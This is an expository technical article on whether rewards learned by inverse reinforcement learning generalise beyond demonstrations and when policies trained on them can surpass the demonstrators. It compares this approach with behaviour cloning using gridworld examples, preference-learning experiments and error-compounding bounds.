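# Whether a reward learned from demonstrations generalises beyond them, and when a policy trained on it can surpass the demonstrators

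## Demonstrations, policies and rewards: what generalising and surpassing mean

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of a person or another program performing it. It suits tasks where good behaviour is easier to show than to specify, such as driving across a city. The simplest method copies the recorded actions. A less direct method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers from the recordings a scoring function that the behaviour seems to serve, then trains a new program to score as highly as it can. People use IRL in the hope that the scoring function will still be right in situations the recordings don't cover, and that a program trained on it might perform better than the demonstrators.

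That person or program is the demonstrator. Many papers write "expert" instead, which usually implies that the behaviour was close to the best possible.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state $s$, an agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. These probabilities are called the dynamics. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward $r(s,a)$ scores a single step. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole run, with the reward $t$ steps after the start multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the return is finite even if the run never ends (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026,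 *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error search for a policy with the highest expected return. It needs a reward, but in imitation learning nobody supplies one. A true reward still exists, in the sense that somebody will eventually judge whether the program did well, but the learner has no access to it.

In this example, an agent moves on a 10 by 10 grid with the goal in the top right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it pushes against the outer edge. The true reward is 1 for the step that enters the goal and 0 for every other step, and the agent stays in the goal once it arrives. The only demonstration starts in the bottom left corner and goes nine steps right along the bottom row, then nine steps up the right-hand column. This is one of 48,620 shortest routes, all 18 steps long and equally good. With $\gamma = 0.9$,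 its return is $0.9^{17}$, about 0.17.

The recording passes through 19 cells, counting the goal, and contains an action for 18 of them. It contains nothing for the other 81 cells. More recordings from the same corner would help less than one might expect. In *Gridworld navigation*, a worked example in the documentation of the software package econirl, 500 simulated agents cross an 8 by 8 grid from a shared starting corner, and the cells off their path still get few visits or none.

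A good deal of the theory rests on one further quantity, the occupancy measure, which Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a policy's statistical "footprint". It records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. If $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at time $t$, then

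$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\bigr].$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries of $d$ sum to one. Discounting gives earlier steps more weight, which shifts $d$ towards the starting state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates this with a two-state engine-replacement problem. Starting from a good machine, the best policy has an occupancy of 0.6897 in the good state, compared with 0.6667 in the undiscounted long run.

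The return follows directly from $d$. The expected return is a sum over time of $\gamma^t$ times the expected reward at time $t$. That expected reward is itself a sum over state-action pairs, each weighted by its probability at time $t$. Swapping the order of the two sums, a step that *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies by uniform convergence, gives

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}p_t(s,a)\,r(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\sum_t \gamma^t p_t(s,a) \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

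In the grid, the only state-action pair with a reward is the action "up" in the cell below the goal. Its occupancy is $0.1 \times 0.9^{17}$, or about 0.017. Multiplying this by the reward of 1 and dividing by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ gives the same 0.17 as before.

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward on state-action pairs, including a true reward that nobody has written down. The measure also determines the policy in every state the policy visits, because dividing $d(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in $s$ gives $\pi(a \mid s)$.

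### Ways of using a recording

Behaviour cloning treats the recording as a set of states labelled with actions and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. The grid supplies 18 such examples. In the 81 unvisited cells, the policy's actions are whatever the chosen class of functions happens to produce, and *Learning from Observation* (2025) says a policy may "hallucinate" actions in such states. Small errors can take the cloned policy into these cells, where it makes further errors.

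Occupancy matching aims at the whole footprint instead of the action in each state. The learner runs its current policy, compares the state-action pairs it visits with the recorded ones, and adjusts until the two distributions agree. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a classifier to tell the learner's pairs from the demonstrator's, and the policy earns a high score for pairs that the classifier takes to be the demonstrator's. A learner that drifts off the bottom row of the grid gets a lower score for it and so has a reason to go back, which cloning does not provide. (Some authors file GAIL under IRL, since the classifier's output acts as a reward during training. But the training is finished when the footprints match, and that is the better guide to what the method can do.)

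*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Reinforcement learning on that reward then yields a policy. If IRL returned "1 for entering the top right cell", training on that reward would give a shortest route from every cell of the grid, including all 81 empty ones. But the recording is just as consistent with a reward of 0 for each recorded action in its recorded cell and −1 for everything else, which encodes the demonstrator's actions but not the goal. Many other rewards also fit the recording.

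### What it is to generalise

The weakest form of generalisation requires a policy to handle states missing from the demonstrations while the dynamics and the goal stay the same, such as starting from the middle of the grid. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) measures this for robots as the success rate over starting states that the demonstrations did not cover.

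Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, found that new episodes in popular benchmarks begin almost where the recorded ones did. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, they recorded one sequence of actions that scored −106.45 and replayed it blindly in 100 new episodes. The average score was −104.87, and the benchmark counts −110 or higher as solved. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they looked up the nearest recorded state at each step and repeated the action found there, which scored 3,530 against the expert's 3,536. Because reusing recorded actions works this well, a high score on these tasks is poor evidence that a method has learned anything transferable.

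A harder requirement is that what the learner took from the recordings still works when the dynamics or the task changes. If a wall across the right-hand column of the grid blocks one upward step, many 18-step routes remain, and a policy trained afresh on "1 for entering the goal" finds one of them. A clone that always repeats the recorded action walks up to the wall and pushes against it forever. A learned reward doesn't prevent this if it only marks the old route. A policy trained on the reward that gives −1 for unrecorded actions also gets stuck at the wall, because pushing incurs no penalty and every detour does.

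No policy can reproduce the expert's recorded occupancy measure here, because occupancy measures depend on the dynamics, which the wall has changed. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) makes the comparison well defined by choosing the policy whose occupancy measure in the new environment is nearest to the expert's in the old one. That policy follows the old path as closely as the new dynamics allow, whether or not the old path is still sensible.

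Gavenski and Rodrigues also tested changed dynamics in a maze environment called Labyrinth. They kept the start and goal in opposite corners of a 5 by 5 maze and moved the walls, using 100 mazes for training and 100 others for the final test. The clone reached the goal in 37% of training mazes and 2% of test mazes. For GAIL the figures were 61% and 3%, and for the best of the six methods they were 75% and 5%. Weak image processing caused part of the drop. With a stronger network, the clone solved every training maze and 53% of the test mazes. These results are little evidence of whether learned *rewards* transfer. In the methods that involve practice, the policy practised only in the training mazes, and nobody retrained a policy in a test maze on a reward learned elsewhere, which is the use of IRL that its advocates propose.

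Moving the goal raises a different problem from moving the walls. A reward for entering the top right cell is useless once the goal moves to the top left, even if it captured the original intention faithfully. To work after the move, the reward would have to refer to something that moves with the goal, such as the colour of the cell. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a robot learning to cross a city quickly from example routes. Copying a right turn made at one intersection doesn't help elsewhere, whereas a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs applies even at intersections the expert never saw.

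Another kind of generalisation is to behaviour better than any recorded. Suppose the grid's recordings had been two indirect walks of 24 and 30 steps. A learned reward generalises in this sense if it scores an 18-step route above both, although the recordings include no route that short. This does not require new states, since the shorter route might use only cells that at least one of the walks crossed. Conversely, a policy can handle every unfamiliar cell and still take routes as indirect as the demonstrators' own.

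### What it is to surpass a demonstrator

A learned policy that "did better" may have outscored a clone trained on the demonstrations, the demonstrators' average return, or their best single run. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) reports scores that allow all three comparisons on eight Atari games. The demonstrations were twelve runs per game by a game-playing program saved at different stages of its training. On Space Invaders, the runs averaged 333 points and the best reached 600. A cloned policy scored 88 and GAIL scored 370. GAIL's result could be called a success or a failure, since it was about four times the clone's score and slightly above the demonstrators' average, but far below their best run.

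Even the favourable readings are doubtful. The clone had to guess the demonstrator's actions from the screen, while GAIL received them. GAIL also trained on different runs from the twelve whose average it beat. Brown and colleagues gave it ten runs from the version of the program that had produced the best of the twelve, because it coped badly with poor demonstrations. GAIL scored below the demonstrators' average on the other seven games, and the clone scored below it on all eight, so beating a clone is sometimes very easy.

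An agent that only imitates can outperform its demonstrator, although Mu and Su (2023) hold in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* that it cannot. Suppose the demonstrator in the grid follows the usual route but wastes one action in ten by pushing against the outer edge, so that the average run takes 20 steps. A clone that reproduces the recorded action frequencies will also average 20, but one that always picks the most frequent action in each cell takes 18, and so beats the average without inferring any reward. It can also beat the best recorded run. Each run has only about a 15% chance of containing no wasted step, so there is a 44% chance that none of five recordings is free of waste. In a game that involves chance, however, the best of many runs is partly lucky, so a policy whose *average* exceeds it has achieved something considerable.

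The room for improvement depends on the demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a suboptimality gap, which is how far the demonstrator's occupancy measure falls short, under a given reward, of the best one the dynamics permit. The gap is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal. It is zero under the true reward for the single 18-step recording, so no method can surpass that demonstrator from that corner. Some studies do not aim for improvement. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures, among other things, how far the learned policy's runs diverge from the expert's, and under that measure an improvement on the expert counts as an error.

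### Practice and fixed data

Learning is offline when it uses a fixed set of recordings and the learner cannot try anything out. The reward can be learned offline even when the policy is not, and the two cases make very different demands on the data. The usual IRL algorithm, as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, adjusts the reward, trains a policy on it, and repeats until neither changes, so even learning the reward requires continual retraining. Brown and colleagues instead fitted their reward to the recordings alone, then trained a policy on it in the game for 50 million frames. This training shows the policy what each action leads to but not what the true reward is, so the policy keeps pursuing the learned reward even if it is wrong.

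In the stricter arrangement, the policy is also trained offline, without interacting with the environment. Mu and Su describe a method that learns a reward by contrasting the demonstrator's observations with a set of unlabelled recordings, uses that reward to score every step in the recordings, and runs reinforcement learning on the scored data. Zhu and colleagues survey a family of methods that compute the scores from the distance between a recorded run's states and the expert's.

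Such methods are limited by coverage, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions a new policy would visit. If the data also include recordings of aimless wandering that cover every action in all 100 cells, the reward "1 for entering the goal" is enough to piece together a shortest route from anywhere. With the 18-step recording alone, even the true reward adds nothing, because the data contain only one action for each cell on the path and don't show where any other action leads.

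## The case for learning a reward instead of copying actions

Advocates of inverse reinforcement learning make strong claims for it when the learner can find out where actions lead, either by practice or from known dynamics. Ng and Russell called the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field in the magazine The Gradient.

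Learning a reward could generalise better than copying actions for three reasons. A reward can be much simpler than the policy it implies, so fewer demonstrations should be enough to identify it. Planning can turn a reward into actions in states that don't appear in the demonstrations. Fitting a reward also involves comparing the demonstrator's behaviour with other behaviour, which gives the learner examples of what to avoid.

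### Counting goals and policies

Policies are typically very complex and rewards often fairly succinct, according to Ge's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. In the grid, for example, suppose the learner knows that the task is to reach one particular cell but not which one. Specifying one of the 100 possible goals takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. A deterministic policy chooses one of four moves in each of the 99 other cells, so there are $4^{99} = 2^{198}$ such policies, and specifying one takes 198 bits.

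The recording covers 18 of the 99 cells, so at two bits per cell it determines 36 of the 198 bits. If the demonstrator takes shortest routes, the same recording fully determines the goal. After the first step right, 90 cells are still possible goals, because a shortest route to a goal in the left-hand column would not leave that column. After nine steps right, ten remain, all in the right-hand column. Each step up removes one more, and only one is left when the run stops in the top right corner.

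This count favours rewards because it compares a short list of rewards with every possible policy. If each of the four moves in each of the 99 cells could have a reward of 0 or −1, specifying a reward would take 396 bits, twice as many as a policy. That larger class includes the reward that only marks the recorded actions. One could also shorten the list of policies. The rule "take a shortest route to cell X, moving sideways before moving up or down" describes 100 policies, one per goal, and a clone restricted to those would learn as quickly as IRL.

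The advocates' argument therefore requires that people can list plausible rewards more easily than plausible policies, and there are good reasons to think they can. To write the list of 100 policies, somebody has to work out the best move in every cell for every goal, which is planning that the learner could do for itself if it had a reward. They also have to anticipate the demonstrator's habits, because many policies can be optimal for the same goal. When the goal is the top right corner, two moves are equally good in each of the 81 cells outside the top row and the right-hand column (not the same 81 that the recording misses), so $2^{81}$ different deterministic policies are optimal. A demonstrator who moved up before moving sideways would do just as well as the one on the list, but their policy would not be on it.

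### Planning, and comparison with other behaviour

Planning with the reward "1 for entering the top right cell" works backwards from the goal. A cell next to the goal has a value of 1, its neighbours further out have 0.9, the next ones 0.81, and so on down to $0.9^{17}$ in the bottom left corner. The best move in any cell is towards a neighbour with a higher value. The knowledge about the 81 unvisited cells comes from the dynamics, since planning doesn't use the recording once the goal is known.

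*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) illustrates the same mechanism with Go. Suppose a learner infers a reward from a very talented player's games, and the reward can depend only on who won. Because this player wins, the learner will infer a reward for winning. Training on that reward can then teach it more about Go than the games contain, since it can find out by trial and error how to win from positions that never came up in them.

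The Go example is persuasive partly because someone has told the learner that the reward depends only on the result. If the reward could also depend on individual moves, it might score the player's favourite openings instead, and a policy trained on it would reproduce the player's style without the strength. The restriction limits which rewards the learner can infer, as the list of 100 goals does in the grid example.

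The third mechanism, comparison, addresses the shortage of mistakes in recordings of competent behaviour, which give a clone few examples of what to avoid. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced comparison for a slightly different reason, to choose among the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. It proposed choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other, sub-optimal policies, which can be done efficiently with linear programming. Later methods often use the learner's own attempts as the other policies.

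The DeepMind group used this kind of comparison in a simulated playroom where one player gives an instruction and another carries it out. They collected 610,608 episodes of people doing this. The agent learned which actions people take through cloning. A GAIL-style classifier scored how human the resulting situations looked, based on short sequences of images and words but not the actions.

A reward learned by comparing the demonstrator's behaviour with other behaviour can penalise actions that are different but no worse. In the grid, a reward that separates the recording as sharply as possible from everything else will give low scores to the other 48,619 shortest routes. A classifier can also separate the two sets of runs using an incidental detail of the data, and *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* warns that it may memorise the exact colour of a patch of pixels in one recording.

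### When only the rules of correctness are simple

The simplicity argument has an exact version for question answering. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that receives questions, each with a demonstrator's answer, and then must answer new questions. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach or wording, and the learner needs to produce only one. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and the demonstrator is always correct.

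Joshi and colleagues assume that the learner has a finite list $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rules for what counts as correct, and that the true rule is on it. They assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. The usual theory of cloning assumes that the demonstrator's *policy* is on a short list. For mathematics homework, that would mean modelling how particular students write their solutions, although the learner only needs to know what makes a solution correct.

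If the demonstrator is always correct, the assumption about rules is weaker than the one about policies. One can turn any list of policies into a list of at most as many rules by counting as correct every answer that a given policy might produce. The reverse conversion fails because each rule is compatible with every way of choosing among its correct answers. In the grid, for example, one goal is compatible with $2^{81}$ policies.

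Maximum likelihood, the standard method of cloning, selects the policy that gives the recorded answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can fail in this setting even with two candidate rules. Suppose the possible answers to every question are 0 and 1. Under the true rule only 0 is correct, so every recorded answer is 0. Under the other rule both answers are correct. The learner may choose any policy that is always correct under at least one of the rules. A policy that answers 0 to every recorded question and 1 to every other question has the highest possible likelihood, because likelihood depends only on the recorded questions. If nearly all the test questions are new, this policy is nearly always wrong. Answering 0 to everything has the same likelihood, so a particular network might well do that, but maximum likelihood does not favour it over the failing policy.

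A shorter list of policies leads to a different failure. Suppose the learner considers only one policy per rule, which picks at random among the answers that are correct under that rule. A question has 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct under the true rule and 10 under a false one. Only one answer is correct under both, and the demonstrator always gives it. The false rule's policy gives that answer with probability 1/10, and the true rule's policy with probability 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule's policy, which is right 10% of the time, however many demonstrations there are. With more possible answers, the success rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

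The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose doesn't try to imitate the demonstrator at all. It starts by giving every rule a weight of 1. For each question it adds up, for every possible answer, the weights of the rules under which that answer is correct, and it gives the answer with the largest total. Then it sees the demonstrator's answer and adjusts the weights:

- If the demonstrator's answer is wrong under a rule, that rule's weight drops to 0.
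- If both answers are correct under the rule, its weight stays the same.
- If the demonstrator's answer is correct under the rule but the learner's own is not, its weight doubles.

In both examples above, this learner is right from the first question because it picks the answer that is correct under both rules.

The doubling works even though nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was wrong, because the total weight never exceeds its starting value $|\mathcal{R}|$, the number of rules. The rules that allow the learner's answer have at least as much total weight as those that allow the demonstrator's. So the weight gained by rules that allow only the demonstrator's answer is at most the weight lost by rules that allow only the learner's. Each time the learner is wrong under the true rule, that rule's weight doubles, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$. Hence $2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|$,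 and the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes.

With a million rules, that is at most 19 mistakes. In a longer version of the paper, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare this with a plain majority vote among the rules that fit the demonstrations so far. The majority vote makes at least 499,999 mistakes on some lists of a million rules.

To get a guarantee for new questions, the learner goes through $m$ demonstrations once, keeps the policy it had at each step, and answers each new question with one of those policies at random. If every demonstrated answer is correct, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its success rate falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

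$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a million rules, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is less than four percentage points. It doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct.

When demonstrators are imperfect, the bound gains a term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that no learner that gives a single answer can avoid this in general. In their example, one of two possible answers is correct, and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time and the learner may fall short by one percentage point, the learner has to find out which answer the demonstrator favours, which takes on the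 order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that may submit two answers and is scored on the better one can submit both. For such learners, the error again shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, whatever the quality of the demonstrator.

These theorems support the claim that simple rewards make learning easier, but they don't show that a learner can recover the reward. Joshi and colleagues stress that the weighted mixture their method uses is neither the true reward nor one that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. They consider finding such a reward from demonstrations alone a harder problem, and an impossible one in their setting. Their learner does well under every rule that might be true, without settling on one. It is guaranteed to nearly match the demonstrator, but not to do better.

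It is also far from practical. A network with $N$ 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32N}$ rules. The number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of that count, $32N$, but a direct implementation has to store and update a weight for every rule.

### Can a learned reward add anything to the data?

The main objection to learning a reward comes from information theory. The reward is computed from the data, and by the data processing inequality no computation on data can increase the information they contain about anything else. Generating new behaviour and scoring it with the learned reward adds no information either. On this view, fitting the policy directly to the data should work at least as well as learning a reward first.

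Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) state the objection in its strongest form in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, then look for an answer. They study language models that learn from preference pairs, in which a person has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Direct methods, such as the popular direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjust the policy until it favours the preferred responses. The reward-based method first fits a reward $r$ under which the probability that response $x$ beats response $y$ is $\sigma(r(x)-r(y))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. It then trains a policy to score highly on that reward.

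Their central theorem is that the two routes can lead to exactly the same policy. Every policy $\pi$ defines a reward, $r_\pi(x) = \log \pi(x)$, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole response $x$. Suppose the learner considers only rewards of this form, with $\pi$ ranging over the same policies that the direct route considers. Both routes then maximise the same function over the same set, so the best-fitting reward is $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the direct route finds. The reward route then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy (a bonus for randomness). That policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r(x))$, which equals $\hat\pi(x)$, so the second stage recovers the direct route's policy. The proof assumes that both stages find the exact optimum. A similar result holds for DPO when the policy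 also has to stay close to a starting model.

SPIN, a recent method for learning from demonstrations, treats the demonstrator's response as preferred and the model's own response as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a simple variant of SPIN, the effects of the rejected responses cancel out on average, leaving ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This happens because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing against each possible response in proportion to its probability changes nothing. Comparing demonstrations with the learner's own behaviour therefore helps only if the comparison affects training in a way that doesn't average out.

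In practice, however, Swamy and colleagues got better results by learning a reward first than by training the policy directly on the preference pairs. They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. Both routes used the same starting model, preference pairs and optimiser (DPO), and each reward model was the language model with a single layer added. On the reward route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the reward route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same as the amount of data varied. A reward fitted to the same pairs could also improve a policy already trained directly on them. This improvement showed up in the training objective too, so it did not depend only on GPT-4o's judgement.

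They then considered six explanations and found evidence against five of them as the whole answer.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole answer |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own responses is valuable in itself | The feedback comes from a reward fitted to the same pairs, so it contains no new human judgement |
| Direct training fails to keep the policy close to the starting model | Both routes used the same penalty for moving away, and the difference remained |
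| The reward route is easier to optimise | Both used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the number of prompts for the policy's own responses barely helped |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | With pairs from the starting model only, a learned reward still improved the directly trained policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They did, but they also predicted familiar kinds of pairs better, and this explanation doesn't account for that |

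These rebuttals vary in strength. The first rebuttal is an argument rather than an experiment. In the test that used only pairs from the starting model, training on a learned reward matched direct training when both began from that model, and did better only when it continued from the directly trained policy.

The sixth explanation, essentially Ng and Russell's, is that in many tasks the reward is a simpler function than the best policy, because judging a result is easier than producing it. In a maze, a few good routes marked as better than anything else can be enough to learn an accurate reward, whereas learning the policy takes data on which way to go at every cell.

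The reward can be simpler than the policy even though each determines the other in this theory, because getting from one to the other takes computation. A policy that outputs preferences among moves in effect contains the long-run value of every move. In the grid, that makes 396 values, such as $0.9^{17}$ for stepping right from the bottom left corner and $0.9^{18}$ for first pushing against the wall. The reward is a single fact about one cell, from which planning computes all of these values.

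Counting alone can't establish the explanation for these language models, because the reward and policy networks were almost the same size. The explanation also assumes that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. If they do, the first stage tends to find a simple reward, and the second stage searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, when the policy network can represent the ideal policy for the fitted reward, this gives the same result as maximum likelihood over that smaller set of policies. In the grid, the smaller set would be the policies that take shortest routes to one of the 100 cells. This also answers the objection from information theory, because learning a reward reduces the number of candidate policies without adding information to the data.

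Swamy and colleagues also tested the explanation on two summarisation tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so the policy had almost nothing to plan. The reward route improved on direct training by at most about one percentage point. The second task used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a summary written by a person. The simplest way to compute that score is to store the human summary, and a model that has stored it can output it just as easily. The reward route gave no improvement on this task, even though a second round of direct training raised the score slightly, which shows that improvement was possible.

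Both outcomes fit the explanation, but each task also changes something else that could explain its outcome. Two-word summaries may not differ much in quality. In the other task, the score depends on the wording of a human summary that the reward model has never seen. The model can hardly predict such a score, so its rankings may have been too poor to help any policy. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as full-sized ones, which is more direct evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

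Swamy and colleagues found that rewards computed from a policy's own probabilities predicted preferences worse than a separate reward model did, and they attributed this to policies being harder to represent. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They trained both kinds of reward to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are tours of a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such tours are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The policy-based reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the separate model on 98.0%, but the same policy could not generate a single correct tour, so a policy can evidently learn to judge answers without learning to produce them.

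Their own explanation is that policy-based rewards depend too much on exact wording. Raising one response's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. This weakens the simplicity explanation for one of the summarisation results, but it doesn't affect the finding that training on a separate reward beat direct training, or the two tests in which that advantage disappeared.

### From preference pairs to demonstrations

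All the summarisation experiments used preference pairs, which, unlike demonstrations, include a response that a person has judged to be worse. The mathematics still applies fairly well to demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to supervised fine-tuning with small changes, and the idea that a simple reward narrows the set of policies doesn't depend on where the reward came from. They also cite work in which learning a reward from demonstrations beat fine-tuning on them. The margin of 10 to 12 points doesn't apply to demonstrations, because it comes from rewards learned from thousands of human judgements of bad summaries.

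A learner that has only demonstrations must supply the worse examples itself, usually by treating its own output as worse than the demonstrator's. This assumption is nearly always correct early in training, but it is correct only about half the time once the learner performs about as well as the demonstrator. If the learner became better than the demonstrator, most of the comparisons used to train its reward would label the worse output as better.

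## The case for copying actions directly

Behaviour cloning doesn't need examples of worse behaviour, because it never compares anything. Given $n$ recordings of $H$ steps each, it maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions by minimising the log-loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)},$$

where $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and action at step $h$ of recording $i$. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same objective. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the log-loss measures how likely the policy is to choose every action in a recording. A policy that gives each of the grid's 18 recorded actions a probability of 0.9 has a 15% chance of choosing all 18. If it gives each of them 0.99, the chance is 83%.

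Cloning is attractive largely because it avoids the parts of reward learning that go wrong. It needs no simulator or practice in the real world, where a half-trained robot can do damage. Its training targets are fixed, whereas GAIL and the usual IRL algorithm keep changing the score while they train the policy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes training on demonstrations as much faster and more focused than reinforcement learning. Cloning also has no learned score for the policy to exploit. Long training on a slightly wrong reward tends to lead a policy towards behaviour that the reward overrates, but cloning's log-loss gives no credit for actions that nobody recorded.

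Cloning is also a reasonable default because, as Swamy and colleagues proved, learning a reward first can lead to exactly the same maximum-likelihood policy. A clone can also surpass the demonstrator by averaging out their random mistakes.

### How small errors compound

The classic objection is that a clone's mistakes take it into states where it makes more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell analysed this in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and each correct step earns 1 point. The clone has a 0.01 chance of choosing a wrong action at each step, and from its first mistake onward it earns nothing. The first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}$ and loses $101-t$ points. Summed over all 100 steps, the expected loss is 37.2 points. If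 the clone could recover at once, each mistake would lose only 1 point, and the expected loss would be 1 point.

Longer runs make this worse because there are more chances to make a mistake and more points to lose after it. With an error rate of 0.001, the expected loss is 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the loss is therefore quadratic. Up to a constant, it is the smaller of $H$ and $\varepsilon H^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate.

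In the first example the bound is $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$ points, the entire return, although the sum was only 37.2. The bound is higher because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the steps of the expert's runs, and the errors need not be spread evenly. A clone that always gets the first step wrong and all the others right has an average error rate of 1%, and it can lose all 100 points.

The bound is therefore pessimistic. It allows for every error being unrecoverable, and it uses no information about what the clone does after leaving the expert's path. In the grid, a clone that pushes against a wall forever never recovers, but one that steps in the wrong direction and then heads for the goal loses only two steps.

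One remedy is DAgger, a method that Ross and others published in 2011. The learner runs its own policy and the expert gives the right action for the states it reaches, so the learner gets examples of how to recover from its mistakes. The expert must be available throughout training and able to say what to do in situations they would never have got into.

### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic about cloning with the log-loss. Their main idea is to count the runs on which the clone departs from the expert, instead of the individual steps at which it does.

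A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose the expert's policy is one of a million deterministic candidates, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with every recorded action. A candidate that departs from the expert on 1% of runs has a $0.99^{2000}$ chance of agreeing with 2,000 recordings, about two in a billion. The chance that any candidate this bad agrees with all of them is below 0.2%. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of a run. The clone that always gets the first step wrong, for instance, contradicts the first recording.

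When the clone departs from the expert's actions, it can lose at most the whole return of that run, whatever it does afterwards. The clone is trained on the expert's runs but departs equally often on its own, because the two runs are identical until the clone first chooses a different action.

Foster and colleagues extend this to log-loss cloning in general. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

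$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner considers and $R$ is the most a run can earn. For a million policies, 10,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of $R$, whether a run takes 100 steps or 100,000.

The horizon disappears from the bound only under three conditions. The expert's policy must be among those the learner considers. The policy must use the same rule or network at every step, or $|\Pi|$ will grow with the length of the run. The maximum return must also stay fixed, as it does when a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows in proportion to $H$, which is still better than $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that in general no method can improve on that growth, even with DAgger-style advice, known dynamics and an expert who can always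 recover from a mistake with little loss of reward.

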